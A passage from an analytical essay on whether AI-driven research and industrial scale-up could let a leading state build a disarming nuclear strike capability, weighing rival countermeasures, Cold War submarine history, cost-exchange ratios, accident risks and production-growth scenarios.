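Rivals could counter orbital interceptors with missiles that burn out sooner. By Wright's timeline, a three-minute burn leaves an interceptor 100 seconds to fly. Cutting the burn to two minutes would leave 40 seconds and raise the number of satellites needed more than sixfold. A faster-burning missile would carry less because it would have to push through thick air at higher speed. Developing one takes years. Russia's Topol-M, designed with a short boost phase to help it evade defenses, first flew in December 1994 and entered trial service three years later.

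Some weapons avoid missile defenses altogether. Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy's coast. Russian television showed a drawing of it in November 2015, apparently by accident. President Putin presented it in March 2018 as one of several responses to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said in October 2025 that it had run on nuclear power in a test for the first time, almost ten years after the drawing appeared and even longer after development began.

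Pimpale does not consider Poseidon, Russia's underwater drone, a major threat because it can reach only coastal targets and a defender could place active sonar and torpedoes near its own main ports. Pimpale also argues that any state able to find missile submarines could find Poseidon. This is plausible if the drone is loud, but it may still be hard to hit. Russia claims it can travel at up to 100 knots, much faster than standard American torpedoes, which would therefore have to meet it nearly head-on. A state planning a first strike would also need this defense working at every large coastal city before it attacked, so it would have one more system to wait for.

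### Soviet submarines in the Cold War

In July 1962, an American listening array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine thousands of kilometers away, near the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the boats had to pass through that gap to threaten most of the United States. Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) describes how the US Navy used this to find and follow them. Seabed arrays showed roughly where a submarine was, and a quieter American submarine followed it, sometimes for its whole patrol. If the follower lost contact, patrol aircraft could often find the target again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were trailing. In 1978, the USS Batfish followed a missile submarine for 44 days.

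Moscow had little idea how vulnerable its submarines were until John Walker began spying for it around the end of 1967. The Soviets used his information and other intelligence to restructure their naval war plans, according to the Submarine Force Museum. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that public statements by American officials since 1970 would also have led a reasonable analyst to infer that the Navy was targeting Soviet missile submarines.

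The first effective fix was a longer-range missile, which from 1973 let Delta-class submarines hit the United States from protected bastions near home. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1985) called this strategy an ironic tribute to American submarine hunting. But Soviet designers had started on the missile in the mid-1960s, before Walker sold anything, so the Delta was not simply a response to his information. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that staying close to home suited a long-standing Soviet preference for defense.

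Quieting its submarines took the Soviet Union much longer. American experts had expected quiet Soviet submarines since the early 1960s, and in 1976 they were still surprised by how loud the new ones were. In 1980, listening devices in Bermuda reportedly tracked a Soviet attack submarine in the Norwegian Sea, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The contest for undersea supremacy*. The Victor III, which entered service in the late 1970s, was the first Soviet class whose quietness surprised the US Navy. The National Interest's *Russia Can Thank Its Spies for the Victor III Submarine* links the improvement to Walker's spying. Owen Cote, who wrote a history of the contest, dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s.

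| Soviet step | Date | Time since Walker began |
|---|---|---|
| Delta submarines with long-range missiles | 1973 | About 5 years |
| Quieter Victor III attack submarine | 1978 | About 10 years |
| Akula, close to American quietness | Mid-1980s | About 17 years |

Much of the delay in quieting submarines was industrial. Shipyards and their suppliers had to remove many small faults, though no single breakthrough was required. One early American submarine of the Sturgeon class was well designed but noisy because of such faults. The Soviet navy had less power over its shipyards than the American navy did, because they belonged to other ministries, and its missile submarines remained louder than its best attack submarines through the 1980s.

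The American advantage was strongest for almost 20 years, from the early 1960s until about 1980, and then shrank but did not disappear. American submarines could still detect a Delta-class submarine as it left port. The Navy also towed long sonar arrays closer to the bastions and reportedly tapped Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the 1980s, later said he felt "very comfortable" about the Navy's ability to strike Soviet missile submarines at short notice. Much of the evidence remains classified. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's research but expected critics to object to its frequent use of "likely" and "could have".

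This never became a disarming capability because submarines were only part of the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union also had about 1,400 missile silos by the early 1980s, and in a crisis it could launch the missiles within minutes. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 under generous assumptions. But the United States deployed only 50 MX missiles with ten warheads each, enough for 500 silos if every warhead worked. It also had no missile defense to stop the surviving missiles.

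In the 1980s the U.S. Navy planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines over weeks of conventional war, which would have given Moscow time to launch their missiles or disperse its other forces. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

A state can avoid the Soviet mistake of waiting for a spy by looking for weaknesses in its own forces. The United States ran a standing program to do this for its missile submarines. Holmboe (1992) writes that the program's managers were guided by what physics allowed rather than what intelligence had observed, and looked for countermeasures to each possible detection method. Such a state starts adapting before N in the inequality has passed.

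### Russian and Chinese reactions to Golden Dome

Russia and China could learn of Golden Dome from public sources. In May 2025, four months after President Trump ordered the shield, they issued a joint statement calling it "deeply destabilizing". China's foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon the plan. The Kremlin's first comment was milder. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the shield a sovereign American matter but said it would require new talks on strategic stability.

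In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, but warned that American preparations to put interceptors in orbit could undo the offer. The treaty has since expired without a replacement, and Russian diplomats were still objecting to the interceptors in September 2026.

These are mostly diplomatic reactions. The weapons best suited to countering American missile defenses, such as Russia's Poseidon and China's new silo missiles, were under development or construction before Golden Dome existed. Both governments had also complained about American missile defenses for decades, so their statements are weak evidence of how much Golden Dome has changed their plans.

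American secrecy may have encouraged Russia and China to prepare for the worst. The Pentagon gave no public details of the missile defense system's more modest first stage until September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. For 20 months, a cautious planner in Moscow or Beijing had to assume that the United States would carry out Trump's order to defend against "peer" adversaries. If the Pentagon's forecast is right, China will have 1,000 warheads about five years before the second stage is due.

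### The cost-exchange ratio

The outcome of a long competition depends on which side can afford to keep adding weapons. In 1985 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, argued that a missile defense was worth deploying only if adding to it cost less than adding the weapons needed to overcome it. This meant that the cost-exchange ratio, the amount the defender must spend to offset each dollar the missile owner spends, had to be below 1. Here the defender is the state planning a disarming strike, because it has to stop the missiles that survive.

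In Pimpale's example, AI lowers the ratio from 10 to 0.1 by making interceptors a hundred times cheaper. But the example assumes that one interceptor is enough to stop each missile.

| What the leader buys for each $1 million missile | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One interceptor at the old price | $10 million | 10 |
| One interceptor at the new price | $100,000 | 0.1 |
| Four, in case some miss | $400,000 | 0.4 |
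| Four for each of eight warheads | $3.2 million | 3.2 |
| The same, with nine good decoys per warhead | $32 million | 32 |
| 780 in orbit, for missiles launched together | $78 million | 78 |

The lower rows overstate the problem in one respect, because a real intercontinental missile costs far more than $1 million. In January 2024 the US Air Force put the cost of its new Sentinel missile at about $162 million each, including a share of the silos and command centers. Against a missile that expensive, even the bottom row would favor the leader. But to break even, the leader would have to buy orbital interceptors for about $208,000 each, which is 99 percent less than the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $22 million.

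The rival can also respond with decoys instead of more missiles. Suppose adding a decoy balloon to an existing missile costs $10,000. If the leader cannot tell the balloon from a warhead and sends four kill vehicles at $100,000 each, it spends 40 times as much as the rival. The leader therefore needs a favorable cost ratio against the rival's cheapest effective countermeasure.

Even with a favorable cost ratio, a rival could add warheads before the leader's defense was ready. Pimpale accepts that a nuclear build-up would work in the short term, because states understand the technology well and can produce it without advanced AI. In the longer term, Pimpale expects the leader to outproduce the rival more cheaply each year. That could eventually happen, but Pimpale also estimates that an effective defense against a weakened retaliation would take three to five years to build. At its recent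 pace, China would add 240 to 400 warheads in that time.

### Whether the leader could answer each countermeasure

Pimpale expects the leader's better AI to defeat each countermeasure faster than the rival can produce the next, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect cheap, simple countermeasures to keep working. The outcome depends on whether the leader can respond with software or needs new hardware. If the rival changes its camouflage every three months and the leader needs one month to notice the change and retrain its software, the leader can find the launchers two-thirds of the time. But if the leader also wants 59 tests without a failure to support a claim of 95 percent reliability, at one test a day, it needs another two months. By then the rival has changed its camouflage again, so the leader never gets to use software it has shown to be that reliable.

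Hardware takes even longer to replace. At 1,600 replacements a year, renewing a constellation of 7,800 interceptors takes almost five years. If the rival's new decoys required a different sensor, AI could design it in a day, but most of the old interceptors would still be in orbit two years later. The rival would only have to put the decoys on the few dozen missiles it expected to survive.

The American search for Soviet mobile missiles gives some support to both sides. The Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missile in 1985, and that July President Reagan ordered an urgent program to target such weapons. Long and Green report that the standard was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them, well short of what a disarming strike needs. A 1988 analysis found a way to retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes, but the Air Force fielded the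 improvement only in the 1990s. It never fielded the stealthy drone meant to watch the launchers.

Yet soon after Soviet rail-mobile missiles entered service in the 1980s, American intelligence reportedly located them by intercepting their radio messages. A countermeasure can create a weakness that its owner does not notice, and an AGI might find many such weaknesses. But Long and Green stress that mapping how mobile missiles operate takes continuous effort. If the rival changes its routes and radio habits, some of that work has to start again.

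The leader could keep its best capabilities secret until it needed them. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, found that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they doubt that the rival could counter it. The weapons a rival hears about may therefore be the ones it is least able to counter. Holmes points out that secrecy can also keep crews from practicing with a weapon in realistic conditions, so it may perform badly or not work at all.

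On balance, the leader's faster research would help most in the first months, before the rival changed its habits, and against forces that depend on software or radio. It would help much less against tunnels, extra silos or submarines in defended waters. A rival that lost hope of protecting its arsenal could also seek a treaty or attack the leader's AI program.

### The dangers of adapting quickly

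The fastest ways to restore deterrence also make an accidental war more likely. The US Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air for much of the 1960s to protect them from surprise attack. One collided with a refueling plane over Spain in 1966, and another crashed in Greenland in 1968. Both accidents scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion, and the Air Force ended the flights after the second.

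Launch on warning adds the risk of launching in response to a false alarm. In 1979 or 1980 (accounts differ), President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call in the night about hundreds of approaching missiles. He was about a minute from telling Carter when he learned in a second call that it was an error. In 1983, a year after the Soviet warning satellites entered service, sunlight reflected from clouds caused them to signal an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

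Less time to decide makes such mistakes harder to catch, and the risk of a launch can grow quickly if false alarms also become more frequent. Suppose a hypothetical state has one serious false alarm every five years, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a launch. The risk over a decade is about 2 percent. If a tense rivalry produced one alarm a year, and shorter decision times raised the chance of a launch to 3 percent per alarm, the risk over a decade would be about 26 percent.

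A state that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of an attack may authorize commanders to launch without their orders. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in the late 1950s, in case an attack made him unreachable. Long and Green describe delegating it to the commanders of mobile missiles as dangerous and only partly effective. Isolated crews might be slow to retaliate, which would give the attacker more time to find them. Long and Green also found no evidence that Pakistan had delegated authority to use even its short-range nuclear weapons, despite strong pressure to do so.

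Ross warns that a threat to second-strike forces would produce both an arms race and a stronger temptation to strike first in a crisis. Pimpale expects governments to shorten decision times before the leading state has finished building any of the new systems. The danger depends partly on how much warning the rival gets. With months of warning, it can build decoys and send more submarines to sea, neither of which forces its leaders to decide in minutes whether to retaliate. A rival that discovers the threat only days before it expects an attack has fewer safe choices.

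## Fast-takeoff scenarios and rapid industrial conversion

A rival has time to adapt mainly because the leader takes years to build new military hardware. Some forecasters think AI will remove that delay by transforming industry as well as research. Fielding time, F, would then depend on industrial conversion, which means redirecting or expanding factories, robots and supply chains to make that hardware at scale.

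### From AI research to factories

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, described a fast takeoff in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, in which hundreds of millions of AGIs would automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he expected the resulting superintelligence to solve robotics soon and make dramatic leaps across science "within years", with an industrial explosion to follow. He thought the economy might grow by 30 percent a year, or even double several times a year. He also expected sensors that could find quiet submarines and mobile launchers, and far better missile defense.

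*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a similar course of events and gives dates for it. A fictional company, with competitors three to nine months behind it, automates its own research during 2027. By early 2028 its AI designs robots at superhuman speed, but the robots still have to be manufactured. The company converts car factories, the American and Chinese governments set up special zones with less red tape, and robot output is on course for a million a month by the middle of the year.

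*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that scarce computing power could slow AI progress, while regulation and factory construction could slow the automation of the economy. *AI 2027* mainly disputes the limit on AI progress, because smarter researchers can use computing power more efficiently. That is a reason to expect superintelligence sooner, but it does not speed up factory construction, on which much of the attacker's schedule depends.

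*The Industrial Explosion*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, describes three stages of AI-driven industrial growth. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold "within a few years". Output would double every 11 months if that took three years, or every 18 months if it took five. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could build a copy of themselves about once a year using current physical technology. In the third, nanotechnology uses very small machines to build things.

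The LessWrong essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines the United States automating military research and getting years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. It also imagines the United States and China filling their interiors with self-replicating factories. Yet it concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, partly because a missile shield would still take years to build.

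Pimpale assumes much slower progress. Even if AI did almost all the design and engineering, Pimpale expects that a new submarine would take five to seven years and new satellites at least one or two. Pimpale's main worry is mass production, which depends on knowledge that factory workers have never written down, so AI cannot easily learn it.

| Scenario | Growth of output | Role of robots |
|---|---|---|
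| Aschenbrenner | 30 percent a year to several doublings a year | Replace human labor once AI solves robotics |
| *AI 2027* | A million robots a month by mid-2028 | Made in converted car factories, then used to build more |
| *The Industrial Explosion* | Tenfold in a few years, then doubling about yearly | Not needed at first, later run the factories |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Explosive, with no rate given | Self-replicating factories |
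| Pimpale | No explosion, breakout in 2 to 5 years | None assumed |

### How much doubling helps

Suppose a factory starts at r satellites a year and its output doubles every d years. After t years it has made

total = (r × d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Starlink provides realistic starting rates. SpaceX launched 120 of the satellites in 2019, the network's first year, and 3,180 in 2025. From 2020 to 2025 the yearly number doubled about every 2.6 years, which happens to match growth of 30 percent a year, the low end of Aschenbrenner's range.

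The table gives the years needed to make 7,800 interceptors, the number in the Congressional Budget Office's design, and 78,000, which could stop 100 missiles launched together if the number of interceptors needed per missile stayed the same.

| Doubling time | 7,800, from 120 a year | 7,800, from 3,180 a year | 78,000, from 120 a year | 78,000, from 3,180 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years | 10.9 | 1.9 | 19.4 | 7.6 |
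| 1 year | 5.5 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| 6 months | 3.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 3 months | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

For the smaller constellation, a high starting rate helps more than rapid growth. A factory that starts at Starlink's 2025 rate and grows no faster than Starlink did would finish as soon as one that starts at 120 a year and doubles its output every three months. Growth matters more for the larger constellation, and most for products that hardly anyone makes today. At a constant three a year, making 1,000 homeland interceptors would take 333 years. If output started at that rate and doubled every year, it would take just under eight years, and if output doubled every six months, about four and a half.

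Rapid growth also shortens the rival's warning. About half of the factory's total output comes in the last doubling period. If output doubles every six months, only about a quarter of the constellation exists a year before it is complete. The rival would have to react to the factories, because waiting to count satellites in orbit would make its response late.

The leader needs a working satellite before mass production can start. The Space Development Agency took three and a half years to reach a first launch, and probably 40 to 60 percent of that was thinking. Removing the thinking time would leave 1.4 to 2.1 years, and better-chosen experiments might halve that to between 8 and 13 months. Making 7,800 satellites would add another 13 months if production started at Starlink's rate and doubled every six months. Rockets might keep up, because SpaceX's plan for more than 100 Starship flights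 a year by 2028 also implies doubling about every six months. The total is about two years, which is the short end of Pimpale's range and leaves no extra time for validation.

A three-month doubling time would be hard to reach with ordinary factories. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasizes generation time, which is how long one pass through a feedback loop takes. The paper is about AI improving AI, but the idea applies to factories too. A robot cannot help build the next factory until its own factory is running. If building and equipping a factory takes nine months, doubling every three months would require each generation of factories to multiply total capacity by eight.

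### Wartime conversion and drones

The Second World War is the usual evidence that industry can grow this fast. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. Annual growth had slowed to about 12 percent by 1944.

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan shows how long industrial conversion can take. Construction began in spring 1941, but the plant had finished few B-24 bombers by the end of 1942 and reached a rate of about one an hour only in 1944. It took this long even though Consolidated Aircraft had already designed and flown the B-24, and Ford had toolmakers, managers and long experience of assembly lines. Ford's tooling suited a fixed design, but the Army Air Forces kept asking for changes as they learned from combat. An interceptor factory would have a similar problem if the rival kept changing its decoys.

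The first Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel, took about eight months to build in 1941. By 1943 the average was about six weeks, and American yards built 2,710 in all. The ships had old-fashioned steam engines because the country could not make enough turbines and gears for both them and the Navy. Some of the welded hulls cracked in cold water, and a few ships broke in two. By the time engineers understood the problem, the yards had built hundreds of ships with the same weakness.

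*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, provides other cases and compares yearly growth before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column converts its figures into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 5 months |
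| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Small first-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |

The fastest cases were in one country that redirected its whole economy. The synthetic rubber industry also started from almost nothing and still took four years to build. By comparison, the Pentagon's targets for Patriot and THAAD interceptors imply doubling production every two to three years, so a government that mobilized as if for war could probably increase production much faster.

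Drone production grew faster in Ukraine than worldwide. Small workshops without the backing of traditional factories grew into an industry making more than 2 million drones a year. They could buy motors, cameras and batteries that other companies already mass-produced.

SpaceX already mass-produces satellite bodies, solar panels and laser links, but nobody mass-produces the infrared seekers that orbital interceptors would need. A crash program would therefore start near Starlink's production rate for some parts and near zero for others, and the slowest part to scale up would determine when interceptors could be fielded. In 1942 the US government stopped civilian car production and converted the plants to make weapons, but that approach depends on having a civilian industry to convert.

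### Robots, factories and electricity

The later stages of an industrial explosion need robots that can do most manual work, and the world makes few of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, a number that had been doubling every six months. They distrust that trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. Robotic arms already do factory work, and companies made about 570,000 of them in 2025, but output was doubling only about every eight years.

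Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual tasks and demand for them surges at the end of 2027. They consider an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million robots a month by mid-2028, or 12 million a year, but that figure includes vehicles and assembly equipment as well as humanoids.

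One reason the Epoch estimate isn't higher is that the first robots can't be made until factories are ready. Building a factory takes six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and usually more than two years in the West. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies can save time by converting existing plants. Ford's conversion of its Louisville plant from gasoline to electric vehicles took 8 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, which is not a large workforce by wartime standards.

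The other obstacle is the precision reducer, a small gearbox that trades a motor's speed for the force to move a joint. The world could make about 500,000 humanoids a year if they got every suitable reducer. Denain and Rivière estimate that suppliers could raise output 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, because reducers do not need the extreme precision or clean rooms of a chip factory. Hands with many joints would use far more reducers, but engineers could choose a plainer design, such as a simple gripper, to avoid the scarce part, as they did with the Liberty ships.

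These estimates leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, so a superintelligence might well expand industry faster. But skeptical and enthusiastic forecasts are sometimes closer to each other than they seem. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects the step from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots to take 10 to 20 years. If production started at 16,000 a year and doubled every year, as in Forethought's robot stage, industry would need about 12 years to make 100 million robots and 15 to make a billion. The skeptic and the enthusiast could therefore both be right about the same growth curve, which would still be too slow for a breakout that depended on 100 million robots.

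A disarming strike does not need that many. Starlink reached 3,180 satellites a year with an ordinary workforce, and building 7,800 interceptors would not require a robot economy. Robots would matter more for building new plants quickly and for the largest jobs, such as covering a submarine bastion with tens of thousands of sensors.

An industrial explosion would also use a great deal of electricity, though the interceptors themselves would use little. Aschenbrenner expected American electricity production to grow by tens of percent before the end of the decade. The United States generated roughly 4,400 terawatt-hours in 2025, and a 20 percent increase would take about 100 gigawatts running continuously, or about 100 large nuclear reactors. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added more than 400 gigawatts of solar and wind capacity. Those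 plants run at full power only part of the time, so the new capacity is equivalent to perhaps 80 to 100 gigawatts of continuous output. China also installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

### Whether organizations would set the pace

Some researchers take AI just as seriously but doubt that its effects will arrive so fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Flight tests slow the development of weapons in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute,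 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That fits the *TasteVal* experiments, in which models probably benefited from quick, clear scores. However, the finding is more relevant to when a takeoff might begin than to how fast it would then go.

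The argument about organizations is harder to dismiss, but it applies less well to weapons than to the economy. New technology spreads slowly partly because millions of firms, customers and regulators each decide when to adopt it, whereas a disarming strike needs only one government and a handful of contractors. The US government ended civilian car production about two months after Pearl Harbor, and a frightened or ambitious government could waive environmental reviews, competitive bidding and most safety rules just as quickly. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat such obstacles as permanent either, and ask, for example, whether simulation could shorten drug trials.

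Missile defense has been slow to develop even though it has always had a single customer. Some of the delay came from rules that a government could drop, such as those under which the Missile Defense Agency spent months approving software for the Next Generation Interceptor. But dropping them would not provide data on the rival's decoys or make a president trust the system.

Wartime examples also make the case for speed look stronger than it is. Each bomber from Willow Run or cargo ship from the Liberty yards helped the war effort a little, but an incomplete missile shield would not support a disarming strike.

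### How far behind the rival is

A fast takeoff would open a large window only if the rival did not go through its own soon afterward. In the invented example, the slow rival notices the threat at month 14 and needs 30 months to adapt. Suppose AI cuts the leader's fielding time from 36 months to 18, and comparable AI would let the rival do its remaining work twice as fast.

| When the rival gets comparable AI | When it recovers | Window |
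|---|---|---|
| Month 7 | Month 29 | 11 months |
| Month 24 | Month 34 | 16 months |
| Never | Month 44 | 26 months |

If the AI gap is shorter than the time this rival takes to notice, the gap does not delay its adaptation, because the rival already has the AI when it starts adapting. Noticing sooner would then help it more than narrowing the gap further.

Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months but thinks it could easily reverse. If AI progress continued at its present pace, that gap might matter little. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, seven months would bring almost six years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

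A delay in starting industrial growth matters more when growth is faster. If two states grow at the same rate from the same starting output, but one begins seven months later, its output is 67 percent of the leader's when doubling takes a year, 45 percent when it takes six months and only 20 percent when it takes three. China's manufacturing output, however, is already about 1.6 times that of the United States by value, which would make up for a seven-month delay as long as doubling took about ten months or more. The state that leads in AI may therefore not be the one that can build fastest. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly suggests that an explosion involving the whole industrial base, rather than software alone, would be more likely to involve countries like China and the Gulf states.

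The rival can also copy the leader's AI, and Pimpale describes three ways to do it. First, ideas leak when researchers change jobs, and AI companies have matched each other's main innovations quickly. Second, spies could steal a model's weights, the numbers that define it, though these can take up several terabytes and are hard to steal unnoticed. Third, the rival can use distillation, training its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies tried this with its Claude models. Pimpale also thinks a rival could set the leader back by several months by combining several kinds of cyberattack, although if a sabotage operation were discovered, the rival might lose the access it needed for theft.

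A leader planning a disarming strike would try to stop all of this by keeping its best models secret. Pimpale expects companies to become more secretive if governments start treating AI as a national security matter, and notes that strict security slows development. But Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

Models with published weights are the simplest way for a state with no AI industry of its own to get advanced AI. Pimpale predicted that Russia would rely on such models and that they would be several years behind the best models. As of late 2026, the best models with published weights are Chinese and trail the leading American models by months. Russia could run them on its own computers without anyone's permission, but it would need enough chips to run them in large numbers, and someone might have trained a hidden weakness into them. Companies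 that now publish their weights might also stop once the models became decisive weapons.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* distinguishes the nuclear powers by their access to AI. China has its own AI companies, so the essay predicts that it will use the time deterrence provides to make its arsenal harder to destroy. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so in the essay's view its economy and weapons would eventually become obsolete. Russia might then collapse politically without being attacked, as the Soviet Union did. The smaller nuclear powers are much easier to disarm, because they have fewer warheads and fewer kinds of launch platform.

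This is plausible over decades, but it applies less to the first few years. An old warhead destroys a city as well as a new one, so Russia's arsenal would lose its value only once the leader could find or stop nearly all of it. That delay protects the smaller nuclear powers less, because the leader might not need an industrial explosion to disarm them.
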